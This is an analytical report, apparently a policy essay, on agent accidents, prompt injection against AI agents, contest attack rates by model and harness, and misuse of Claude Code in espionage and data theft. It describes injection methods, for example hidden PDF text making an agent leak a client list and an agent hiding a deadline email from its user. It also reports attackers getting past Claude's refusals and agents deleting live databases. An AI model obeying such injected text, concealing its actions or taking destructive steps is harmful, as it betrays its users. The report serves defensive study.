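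All these counts depend on what people choose to publish. A small firm that restores its files from a backup has no reason to tell anyone, and Halamish and Tokarev think they have found only a fraction of the cases. Errors in press reports can also add false cases or put real ones in the wrong group. For five days, anyone compiling a database from headlines could have listed the Swedish season as an agent accident. Mallett wrongly wrote in an article on PocketOS that Anthropic operates Cursor, so anyone who relied on it to compare third-party products with others would have misclassified the accident.

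The counts also leave out the tasks that went well. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents and OpenClaw. If the number of tasks grew faster than the number of accidents, agents were becoming safer per task during the same period. The counts alone can't show whether agents were becoming safer or more dangerous per task.

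The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that 53% of the organisations it surveyed had seen agents exceed their intended permissions, and 47% had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. The survey doesn't give a rate per task, because each organisation counts once whether it has one agent or 10,000. Some of the security incidents may also have involved an attacker. Zenity, which sells security software for AI, paid for the survey.

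### Reporting that would settle the rate

The missing number is a simple ratio:

accident rate = destructive accidents / actions that could have destroyed something

Product makers and model providers are best placed to calculate it, because agents' tool calls pass through their systems. Anthropic has already shown that a provider can sample these calls and estimate how many are irreversible. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. It could support this by publishing how many changes engineers and agents each made to live systems, and how many of those changes caused a failure. These figures would also allow a comparison with people doing the same work, which no incident count provides.

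Each accident report would need to include the product, the model, their versions, what the agent could access, which approval settings were on, what command it ran, and the loss before and after recovery. Reports should also cover near misses. Replit's customer and PocketOS both got their data back, so a count of permanent losses would leave out two of the most informative cases.

Comparing the accident rates of two products would require a large but realistic amount of data. Suppose the safer product has one destructive accident per 10 million consequential actions, the rate assumed earlier for a million agents, and the other has twice that rate. To tell them apart reliably, researchers would need roughly 250 million actions from each product, which would produce about 25 accidents for the safer one and 50 for the other. About 14,000 agents of each product, each taking 50 consequential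 actions a day, would reach that total in a year.

Cursor lets customers run different models in the same harness, so its maker could separate the model's contribution to accidents from the product's by comparing accident rates between models in its logs. It would have to compare similar tasks with similar access, because customers may save the strongest models for the riskiest work.

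## Hijacked agents and how far one attack can spread

In the accidents at Replit and PocketOS, the agents were working on tasks their users had given them. An outsider can also turn an agent against its user through prompt injection, which means putting instructions in text the agent will read, and doesn't need a stolen password to do it. This matters for the higher levels of harm too, because an attacker can put the same text where thousands of agents will read it.

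### Instructions and data in one stream

Everything in an agent's prompt, from the product maker's rules to a stranger's email, reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens. The harness labels each part with its source, and providers train their models to give a stranger's text less authority than the user's. But the labels are part of the same sequence, and training gets models to follow them only most of the time. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models can't reliably judge an instruction's importance by where it came from.

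He named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form field meant for something like a surname, and a carelessly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Today's language models have no equivalent separation, and they are useful largely because they follow instructions in ordinary language. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

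### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines three things: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can control, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. An agent that can read and send mail has all three, because an inbox contains private messages and messages from strangers. Removing the "send" tool may not be enough, since almost any tool that contacts the internet can carry data out.

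The product maker usually creates these conditions. In September 2025 the workplace software company Notion released agents that could read a customer's files and search the web. A researcher, Abi Raghuram, showed that hidden text in a PDF could make the agent, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, send a company's client list to an outsider. Claude wrongly followed the hidden text, but Notion chose to give it both the files and the search tool. Willison suggested a short-term fix that restricted the search tool without changing the model.

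Anthropic fixed a similar flaw in its own chat product the same way, by limiting which links Claude's tool for opening web pages could follow. Another researcher, Ayush Paul, had got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer through that tool.

Users can also create the conditions for an attack themselves. Someone might connect an agent that reads company files to a second supplier's tool that reads public bug reports and a third supplier's tool that posts messages. Each supplier may have secured its own tool, but none controls the combination. Willison therefore thinks suppliers can't protect people who mix tools like this.

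Willison's three conditions apply only to theft. An agent that reads strangers' text and has permission to delete files can destroy its user's work even if it has no access to secrets and no way to send data out. Blocking the agent from sending data out, which Willison considers the easiest remedy, would not prevent this.

Defenders of the inheritance view can fairly argue that a model that never followed a stranger's instructions would be safe in all these products. The strength of this argument depends on how often current models resist such instructions and whether the harness changes the result.

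### Two large public contests

The security company Gray Swan tested how well AI agents resist attacks by paying people to attack them. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts against agents running 22 different models in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, including repeated successes against every model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%.

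A second contest used newer models and a stricter rule. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final message to the user. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. Text hidden in a marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

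These participants could read the conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which real attackers usually can't do. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as upper limits for an attack with a single exchange. However, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts for every model, and attacks succeeded even against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

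The 17-fold difference between the best and worst models supports the view that model providers should do the work of preventing hijacking. But more capable models weren't reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on difficult science questions and the rate at which attacks on it succeeded was −0.31, which could be due to chance with only 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues think the provider's training matters more than the model's general ability, so a product maker can't assume that buying a more capable model will prevent hijacking.

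### The same model in different harnesses

Both contests compared models more than products. Two later studies put the same model into several harnesses that people use for personal agents.

In *CLAWSAFETY*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 120 test cases around realistic jobs in software engineering, finance, healthcare, law and running computer systems. Each case was a long working session in which the agent encountered the attacker's text in an email, a web page or a skill file, which tells an agent how to do a particular job. They ran each case three times and used the majority result. In OpenClaw, attacks succeeded in 40.0% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75.0% with GPT-5.1, and the rates for three other models fell in between.

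Changing the harness had a smaller effect. Sonnet 4.6's rate was 45.8% in NemoClaw, a version of OpenClaw that runs inside Nvidia's sandbox, and 48.6% in a lightweight harness called Nanobot. With 120 cases each, an 8.6-point difference could be chance. The sandbox didn't help, but an attack could count as successful when the attacker's false details ended up in a draft email or a settings file, and a sandbox that limits network connections doesn't prevent that.

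The model also affected what kind of damage an attacker could do. In these tests, Sonnet 4.6 never passed on a password or took a destructive action, while GPT-5.1 did each in at least 60% of the relevant cases. But 65% of attempts to extract data from Sonnet 4.6 worked. These rates are high partly because Wei and colleagues refined their attacks by repeatedly testing them on leading models.

Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, found much larger differences between harnesses. They wrote 128 cases covering an agent's whole working life, from setting it up and installing add-ons to cleaning up after an attack. They ran each case three times, and four models went through all three harnesses:

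| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 65.6% | 55.2% |

Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded more than four times as often in OpenClaw as in Nanobot, and the 42-point difference is far too large to be chance. The model completed over 92% of the harmless work in both, so the lower rate in Nanobot didn't come from doing less work. Bai and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because harnesses differ in how they tell the model where a text came from and what the agent is allowed to do, but they didn't isolate the cause. An AI judge scored the runs, and its verdicts on whether an attack succeeded matched programmed checks about 90% of the time.

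No harness was safest for every model. HarnessRisk found lower attack rates for Nanobot than for OpenClaw with all four models, but ClawSafety found a slightly higher rate for Nanobot with Sonnet 4.6. A product maker therefore can't rely on another company's result for the same harness with a different model.

Recognising an attack often didn't stop it. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 pointed out a security risk in 92.2% of runs, yet the attack succeeded in 54.7%. So in at least 46.9% of runs, the agent both identified a risk and did what the attacker wanted, though it may sometimes have noticed the risk only afterwards. This weakens the idea that a model better at spotting attacks would be enough to stop them. A harness that blocked risky actions after such a warning might have stopped many of these attacks without changing the model.

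### Browser agents from 2025 to 2026

In Anthropic's own tests, browser agents have become much harder to hijack. When the company previewed Claude for Chrome in August 2025, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. Better safeguards later cut the rate to 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, against an attacker that combined several known techniques.

The company has since moved to a harder test, so later figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The current version has 129 simulated environments, and a professional attacker gets ten attempts in each. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, compares the models on their own with the same models in "auto mode", which flags suspicious incoming text and uses a classifier to block dangerous actions.

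| Model, with extended reasoning | Without safeguards | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |

Better training and a better product both helped. Without any safeguards, Opus 5 resisted attacks far better than Opus 4.8, and auto mode cut successful attacks on Mythos 5 from 29.7% to zero without changing its weights. This result is some of the best evidence for the containment view.

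Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run another test, with ten attempts in each of 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded when Codex reviewed the agent's actions. Changing that one setting to give the agent full access more than tripled the rate, to 19.03%. OpenAI has since released a new version of the review feature, which may do better.

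Attacks could still succeed despite a score of zero. If an attacker could succeed in 2% of environments like Anthropic's, a test of 129 environments would still show no successes about 7% of the time. Willison called for more independent confirmation and described a kind of attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. Within weeks of the announcement, Johann Rehberger, who had earlier found the flaw in Manus, reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*).

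Auto mode is also part of Anthropic's own products. A company that builds a browser agent on the same model starts closer to the rate without safeguards, unless it builds or buys similar checks. It may also struggle to choose the most resistant model, because providers test different things. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection in only one setting and used attacks OpenAI already knew about.

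### One text that works on many agents

Average success rates understate how far one attack could spread. An attacker who wants to reach thousands of agents can test many texts in private and publish only one that works.

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks and found that, for the Claude and GPT models, an attack that had worked once worked again on the same model at least half the time. By contrast, a random attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about once in 200 tries.

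Using a variety of models offers less protection than one might hope. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also worked on every other model, with success rates from 44% to 81%. Attacks rarely transferred in the other direction, and none of those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One participant's template, with small wording changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. After the 2025 contest, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* had already warned that such shared weaknesses could make different AI systems fail together.

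However, the reruns used the same conversations and tools as the original scenarios. Agents that read a text on a public web page would be in the middle of many different tasks, and the text might suit few of them. An attacker also couldn't see the agents' conversations in advance. The share of agents that followed the text would probably be lower, but the contest didn't measure by how much.

Some services already send prompts to many agents at once. In December 2026 the cloud computing company Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for data from users' computers and for the agents' own operating instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the prompts were part of the company's measures against abuse. An intruder who took over a similar service could send agents harmful requests the same way, though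 the case doesn't show how many agents would obey them.

An attack can also outlast the session in which it happens. In HarnessRisk, the attacker's influence remained in the agent's memory, settings or add-ons in 4% to 24% of runs, depending on the model and harness. If agents share a memory or a settings file, as colleagues' agents might, one hijacked session could affect the other agents.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to use against AI agents. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke agents in different ways within ten days in July 2026, with targets that included Claude for Chrome. Such demonstrations don't show that criminals have stolen anything, however, and in September 2025 Willison told The Economist that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because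 of this". He later predicted that coding agents would have a security disaster in 2026 comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

### Spread through shared software and credentials

Attackers can also reach many users through parts that their agents share, and some of these attacks never need to fool a model.

OpenClaw spread to a very large number of home and office computers in early 2026. Security companies scanning the internet soon found tens of thousands of installations that outsiders could reach. Not all of these were necessarily open to intruders, but OpenClaw's default settings had left the gateway without a password. Anyone who got in could use whatever the agent could, which might include email accounts and saved passwords. The agent made an ordinary security gap more serious by gathering so much access in one place.

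OpenClaw users also shared add-ons through a public marketplace called ClawHub. In February 2026 the security company Koi checked 2,857 of them and found 341 that were malicious, most of them from a single campaign. Many were designed to trick users into installing a program that steals passwords, an old method that doesn't need an AI model. But an add-on can also contain instructions for the agent, and agents tend to trust them. In ClawSafety, attacks through skill files succeeded in 69.4% of cases on average, compared with 38.4% for web pages. A popular malicious add-on would therefore reach many users and have a high success rate.

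The compromise of Cline, an open-source coding agent, seems to have begun with another AI agent, which ran Claude and which Cline's developers used to sort incoming bug reports. Anyone could submit a report. The security researcher Adnan Khan warned that an outsider could use one to hijack this agent and eventually reach the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. On February 17, 2026, someone used a stolen credential to publish an altered version that also installed OpenClaw on users' computers without their consent. Users downloaded it about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours before Cline replaced it.

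The thief appears to have exploited the weakness that Khan described. If so, the thief got in through prompt injection, then spread the altered version through an ordinary software update. The 4,000 computers would have received it whatever model their owners used, and however well that model resisted hijacking. The damage was small because OpenClaw is not malicious, but the thief could have sent out something worse.

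The widest-reaching case began with a break-in at the company Salesloft and didn't involve fooling a model. Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Drift connects to the businesses' other systems, such as the customer records they keep with Salesforce. The intruders stole the access tokens for these connections and used them in August 2025 to copy data from the businesses' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat intelligence team said that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

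The intruders used the tokens directly, so Drift's model could not have caused or prevented the theft. A conventional chat program with the same connections would have been just as useful to them. The theft is still relevant to agent products because companies want agents that connect to everything, and each new connection adds to the credentials the product maker holds.

| Event | Did it need an AI agent? | What let it reach many users |
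|---|---|---|
| Exposed OpenClaw installations | No, though the agent's access raised the stakes | The same default settings |
| Malicious OpenClaw add-ons | Often not, because many targeted the user | A public marketplace |
| Cline | Apparently for the first step only | A software update |
| Salesloft Drift | No | Access tokens held by one company |
| Alibaba Cloud's prompts | Yes | A service that many agents used |

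The cases that needed no agent account for most of the attacks' reach, so they still matter, but counting all five cases as "AI attacks" would exaggerate the danger from hijacked models. Better training could have helped mainly with Cline's first step, add-ons that address the agent, and prompts like Alibaba Cloud's. Product makers could have improved OpenClaw's default settings, the add-on marketplace, and the protection of publishing credentials and access tokens.

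### Whether one attack could cause a catastrophe

An attack through hijacked agents can cause harm on SB 53's scale only if the attacker's text or software reaches a large number of agents and many of them follow it, even though they are doing different jobs. Those agents also need access to something valuable, and the damage has to happen before anyone notices and be hard to undo.

Most of these steps have already happened in separate cases. Attackers reached hundreds of companies through one product, Drift, and an altered version of the Cline agent reached thousands of computers within hours. In the contests, some attack texts worked on several models. At PocketOS, an agent with a powerful token destroyed the company's live database in seconds.

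No publicly known attack has combined wide reach with a large loss for each victim. The altered version of Cline reached thousands of people but did them little harm. The contest attacks did serious simulated damage, but only in scenarios that the attackers could study beforehand. To do both, an attacker would need a text that makes thousands of agents, with different tools and tasks, each cause a large loss.

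An attacker who manages that could cause harm on this scale. At the earlier figure of $20,000 per victim, a text that worked on half of the agents that read it would cause $1 billion in losses after reaching 100,000 of them. If it worked on only one in 200, it would have to reach 10 million to cause the same losses. The losses therefore depend heavily on how well a text works across different tasks, which is the quantity researchers know least about.

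An attack through a shared update or a store of credentials is the more plausible route to a financial catastrophe with present models. The attacker doesn't have to fool each agent separately, and similar attacks on ordinary software have already come close to this scale. The total cost of the Drift theft is unknown, but it would have reached about $1 billion if 700 organisations had lost an average of $1.4 million each. Agents could make such an attack worse, because an altered agent could search each victim's files for whatever is most valuable, whereas conventional malicious software mostly does what its author planned in advance.

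It is much harder to imagine one hijacking killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people today. The attacker would need agents that control medical equipment, industrial machinery or something similarly dangerous, with no person or separate safety system in between. Anthropic's sample of tool calls suggested that few customers use agents this way so far. That could change without better models if hospitals and factories gave agents more access to their equipment.

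People who hold the containment view can reply that attacks that spread widely also attract attention quickly. Cline replaced the altered version the same day. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens after discovering the theft, but by then the intruders had been copying data for more than a week. A quick response limits visible attacks, such as mass deletion, but helps less with theft, especially if the agent hides what it has done, as the second contest required. Users may not be a reliable check either. In a study Anthropic reported, 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command only 13.6% of the time.

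### Evidence that would show the danger

Researchers could measure the missing quantity safely. They could recruit 1,000 people who already use agents from several product makers, and with their consent place a harmless instruction in web pages and documents that the agents come across in normal work. The instruction might ask the agent to write a particular word in a log. For each text, the researchers would record

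reach = agents that followed the text / agents that read it

The share of agents hijacked by the most effective text matters more than the average across texts, because a real attacker would choose the most effective one. If the best of several hundred texts hijacked 1% of the agents, prompt injection alone would be an unlikely route to a catastrophe. If it hijacked 30% of agents across different products and tasks, whether an attack could cause a billion dollars in damage would depend mostly on what those agents could access. The study should also record how long it takes a user or product maker to notice the hijacking.

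Product makers could publish how many installations meet all three of Willison's conditions, and how many can make payments or delete records without a person's approval. Nobody else can supply these figures. Reports of real attacks should include the source of the harmful text or software. Without that detail, 500 small losses at unrelated firms could look like separate accidents even if they had a single cause.

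## Deliberate misuse of agents built on available models

Attackers can rent or download a model and build their own harness around it instead of hijacking someone else's agent. People were breaking into networks long before language models existed, so an attack that uses an agent might have happened anyway. The agent may have let someone cause serious harm that they couldn't have caused before, or it may only have made the attack cheaper.

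### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

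The group had built its own control software around Claude Code. The software divided each attack into small technical jobs, gave them to separate copies of Claude and combined the results. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the attackers told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. As in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example, the model lacked the context that made the work harmful.

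Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, which slowed the attackers down because they had to check its results.

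These figures show how much labour the group saved, but not that the group would have failed without AI. A state can hire hackers, and the group mostly used standard security-testing programs that anyone can download.

Outsiders couldn't check much of Anthropic's account. The *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026), from the security company Check Point Research, notes that independent researchers disputed the account because Anthropic published no technical traces of the attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers. Only Anthropic's monitoring had detected the campaign. Anthropic may benefit from making its model sound powerful, but it has little reason to invent a story in which spies use its product.

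Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, compared the espionage group with other attackers. They gave a risk score from 0 to 100 to each of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. The group scored 100, yet it used only 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of attacks, fewer than some low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute this to the group's harness, which let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another. The scores are partly circular because they include how much the model contributed to the harm, so a group that automates more will tend to score higher.

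Guru and colleagues also found that accounts had similar scores whether they used Anthropic's chat product, its coding agent or its paid developer interface. Only a harness that the attackers wrote themselves seems to have mattered, and attackers who can write one depend less on what product makers sell.

### The theft of Mexican government data

Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one person or a small group used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into Mexican government agencies. The Israeli startup Gambit Security found the attacker's conversations with Claude in material openly available online. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the attacker took 150 gigabytes, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the records must include companies, duplicates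 or people who have died.

The attacker claimed to be looking for security flaws as part of a legitimate reward programme, but Claude objected when the instructions included hiding evidence. The attacker then changed approach and got past the refusals. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* says this took 40 minutes. Claude refused some later requests too, but it still generated and ran about 75% of the remote activity, according to Gambit.

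OpenAI said that its models refused the attacker's requests, but Gambit's technical report describes a program that passed stolen data through GPT-4.1 and produced 2,597 reports on 305 servers. If Gambit is right, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, was good enough for this part of the attack.

Some alleged victims also disputed the story. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. Gambit announced $61 million in funding the day it published its findings, so it stood to gain from the publicity. But Anthropic confirmed the misuse, and the industrial security company Dragos examined over 350 files from one intrusion, at Monterrey's water utility.

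According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker had asked Claude to explore the utility's office network and showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial control systems. Claude identified one server as a gateway to the equipment that runs the water supply, rated it a valuable target and looked for a way in. The attempt failed at the login page, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the equipment.

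Dragos concludes that the AI supplied no new ability to attack industrial systems and mainly saved time and effort. This is true for skilled attackers, but this attacker might never have noticed the gateway without the agent. For them, the agent made a new kind of attack possible, even though the attack failed.

The theft reached the middle of the three levels of harm, if losing control of personal data counts as harm to the people affected. Gambit didn't know what the attacker had done with the records. Nobody has published an estimate of the total cost, but it would reach $1 billion if the average were about $5 for each taxpayer record. Gambit's chief strategy officer said the attacker could just as easily have destroyed the data. If so, the attacker's aims limited the damage more than the agent's abilities did.

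### Cheaper attacks and new victims

By the summer of 2026, much smaller groups were working in a similar way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One French-speaking activist ran Claude for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, attacking 42 organisations connected with European politics and getting inside at least 14. Criminals linked to a group called ShinyHunters broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work in part of that operation. Anthropic says such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

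It also says that none of these attacks depended on an entirely new technique, and that "the economics of the attacks have changed". However, the activist used a flaw that nobody had documented, and a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates found several new ones in a major security product. An agent that finds unknown flaws does more than routine labour, although skilled researchers could already find such flaws.

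Lower costs can also create victims who would otherwise have been safe. An attacker who wants money will find a target worth attacking when

p × V > C

where p is the chance of success, V is what the attacker would gain and C is the cost of trying. Suppose a small firm's data would bring $20,000 and an attack has a one in ten chance of working. The expected gain is $2,000, so nobody would spend $10,000 on skilled labour to attack it. If an agent cuts the cost to $200, the firm becomes a profitable target. For that firm, "only cheaper" means the difference between safety and an attack.

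If thieves could take $50 million from a bank, the same 10% chance of success would give an expected gain of $5 million, so a team costing $1 million was already worth hiring without agents. Agents increase the thieves' profit and let them attack more banks at once. Cheaper labour should therefore add most to the number of small and medium losses. It adds less to the chance of a single catastrophe, because the richest targets were already worth the cost of attacking. The exception is an attacker who previously could not find enough skilled people at any price.

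Fraud follows a similar pattern. In a July 2026 paper, security engineer Eric Rescorla describes two cases. A mother paid $15,000 after criminals used AI to imitate her daughter, who seemed to be in legal trouble. A Swiss businessman transferred several million francs after criminals copied his business partner's voice. Rescorla doesn't say that either case involved an agent, and imitating a voice doesn't require one. An agent could help criminals defraud more people by finding victims, contacting them and keeping track of many conversations. It would take about 67,000 losses of $15,000 to reach $1 billion, and these separate frauds probably wouldn't count as a single incident under SB 53.

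Anthropic reports a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud their users. It also found a criminal group that sold cheap access to "Claude" but gave buyers another model. The group used its software to steal the buyers' account credentials, which it sold to other resellers.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency linked the rise to agent software originally built for authorised security testing. Attackers were combining this software with cheap open-weight models or with model access from illegal resellers. The main program of this kind at the time was Artex, which was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The FBI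 said that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

Like a mail agent or a coding assistant, these agents are built on other companies' models. The NCSC said they work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. But it said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents are also easy to detect, at least for now. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that some attacks caused downtime and others gave attackers a lasting foothold in a network.

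The NCSC didn't publish a count, but Japan's privacy regulator did. It received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com (November 2026), compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate had therefore risen roughly eightfold or more. Many of the breaches may have involved AI, but the figure covers all unauthorised access. One break-in at a shared supplier could also lead many of its customers to file reports.

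Newsweek reported in December 2026 that the FBI had warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. Disrupting that infrastructure would reach the middle level of harm, but a warning of such campaigns doesn't establish that any attack has succeeded.

Earlier statements from Britain make the timing less clear. On September 22, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) still reported no matching rise in exploitation. The NCSC may have recognised the trend only later, or AI-assisted attacks may have increased while the total number of attacks changed less.

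### Better tools or better models

The autumn attacks are hard to interpret because models improved in the same months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and open-weight models had improved over the summer. The NCSC's description is some evidence that harnesses and access caused the rise, since the attackers used cheap models and old weaknesses. Anthropic's cases also support this view. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models, which are more capable than the ones the attackers used. Public attack software such as PentAGI now gives anyone who downloads it much of what the espionage group had to build for itself.

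But PentAGI alone can't explain the timing, because criminals were already using it before September. A newer program such as Artex, better open-weight models, or cheaper resold access might explain it. In Singer and colleagues' experiments, an attack program with no language model made little progress, so the software probably needs a fairly good model to be worth using.

Attackers also seem to value better models. One Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, with the stated goal of reaching an unreleased Claude model, but never reached it. The NCSC had stressed old weaknesses in November, but in December it wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for all organisations.

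In Guru and colleagues' study, which covered March 2025 to March 2026, the share of banned accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from about 33% in the first half to 56% in the second. Better models or better harnesses could have caused the rise, so the figures can support either side. Guru and colleagues say better detection may also have contributed.

The attackers didn't need a model better than the best on the market, so the rise could have happened even if the leading laboratories had stopped improving their models that summer. It might not have happened if the attackers had kept using the same models all year, because some may have switched to better ones.

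The two explanations predict different evidence:

| Evidence | If harnesses and access caused the rise | If better models caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Models found in attacks | Many released well before the rise | Mostly recent releases |
| Timing | Attacks increase after a new attack program appears or access gets cheaper | Attacks increase after a new model appears, with several attack programs |
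| An old model in a new attack program | Succeeds often | Succeeds rarely |
| A new model in an old attack program | Succeeds little more than before | Succeeds much more than before |

Researchers could collect some of this evidence with decoys, which are computers that look real but hold nothing of value. Suppose they keep the defences of 1,000 decoys unchanged, and 100 of 10,000 attempted break-ins succeed in one month. If 400 of 40,000 attempts succeed the next month, attacks have become more common but no more skilful. If 400 of 10,000 succeed, attackers have become more skilful. Researchers can't tell these two cases apart using Japan's count of breaches, because it leaves out failed attempts.

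Decoys alone wouldn't show whether a higher success rate came from the model or the harness. To find out, investigators need to record which attack program and model each attacker used, the version of each, and how long the weakness had been public. In the Mexican case, they could recover much of this from the attacker's conversations. Providers have similar records for models they host, but not for models that attackers run on their own computers. Even the attackers may not know which model they used, since some resellers secretly substitute another one.

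### Whether anyone can prevent misuse

Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, says that existing models are already capable enough to be useful to attackers, and that preventing misuse by sophisticated users "is not practical". Providers can filter requests to the models they host and train those models to refuse harmful ones, but attackers keep finding ways around both measures. Attackers can also download an open-weight model, run it without filters and retrain it to stop refusing, with little loss of ability. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights.

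He adds that people still have much to discover about what current models can do. Even if progress on models stopped today, he expects both honest and malicious users to keep building new systems with them. A model can often do a new task once someone gives it the tools and instructions. This agrees with the experiments in which a new harness let an unchanged model break into many more simulated networks. He concludes that policy should also reduce the damage from misuse, for example by helping hospitals, power companies and widely used open-source projects fix their software.

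His claim is about sophisticated users, so refusals may still stop or delay others. Claude's objections slowed the attacker in Mexico and might have made a less determined person give up. Attackers who turn to open-weight models also have to pay for computing, and Rescorla describes those models as roughly six months to a year behind the best. Defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws first with better models.

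Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce its stronger models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. This is limited evidence against him, because Anthropic could report only the misuse it detected, and attackers who failed with those models could use others.

Rescorla is less certain about weapons that could kill many people. For nuclear weapons, he thinks obtaining the material is much harder than designing a basic device, and an agent that only searches and writes can't supply it. Materials for chemical and biological weapons are often easier to get, but the laboratory work is difficult and can be dangerous to the people doing it. An AI model that explained the techniques well might therefore help, and he cites evidence that models can answer some questions about biological laboratory work better than experts. That evidence doesn't establish whether an agent could bring an untrained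 person through the whole process, because answering questions correctly is only part of the work.

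## Who can limit the harm: model providers, product makers and the law

Rescorla recommends reducing the damage from misuse, which is partly a job for hospitals, power companies and software projects. But the companies behind agent products can also prevent harm without changing how capable the model is. Model providers can make a model harder to hijack and refuse to serve some customers, while product makers control what an agent can access. The law determines whether they have to take these steps.

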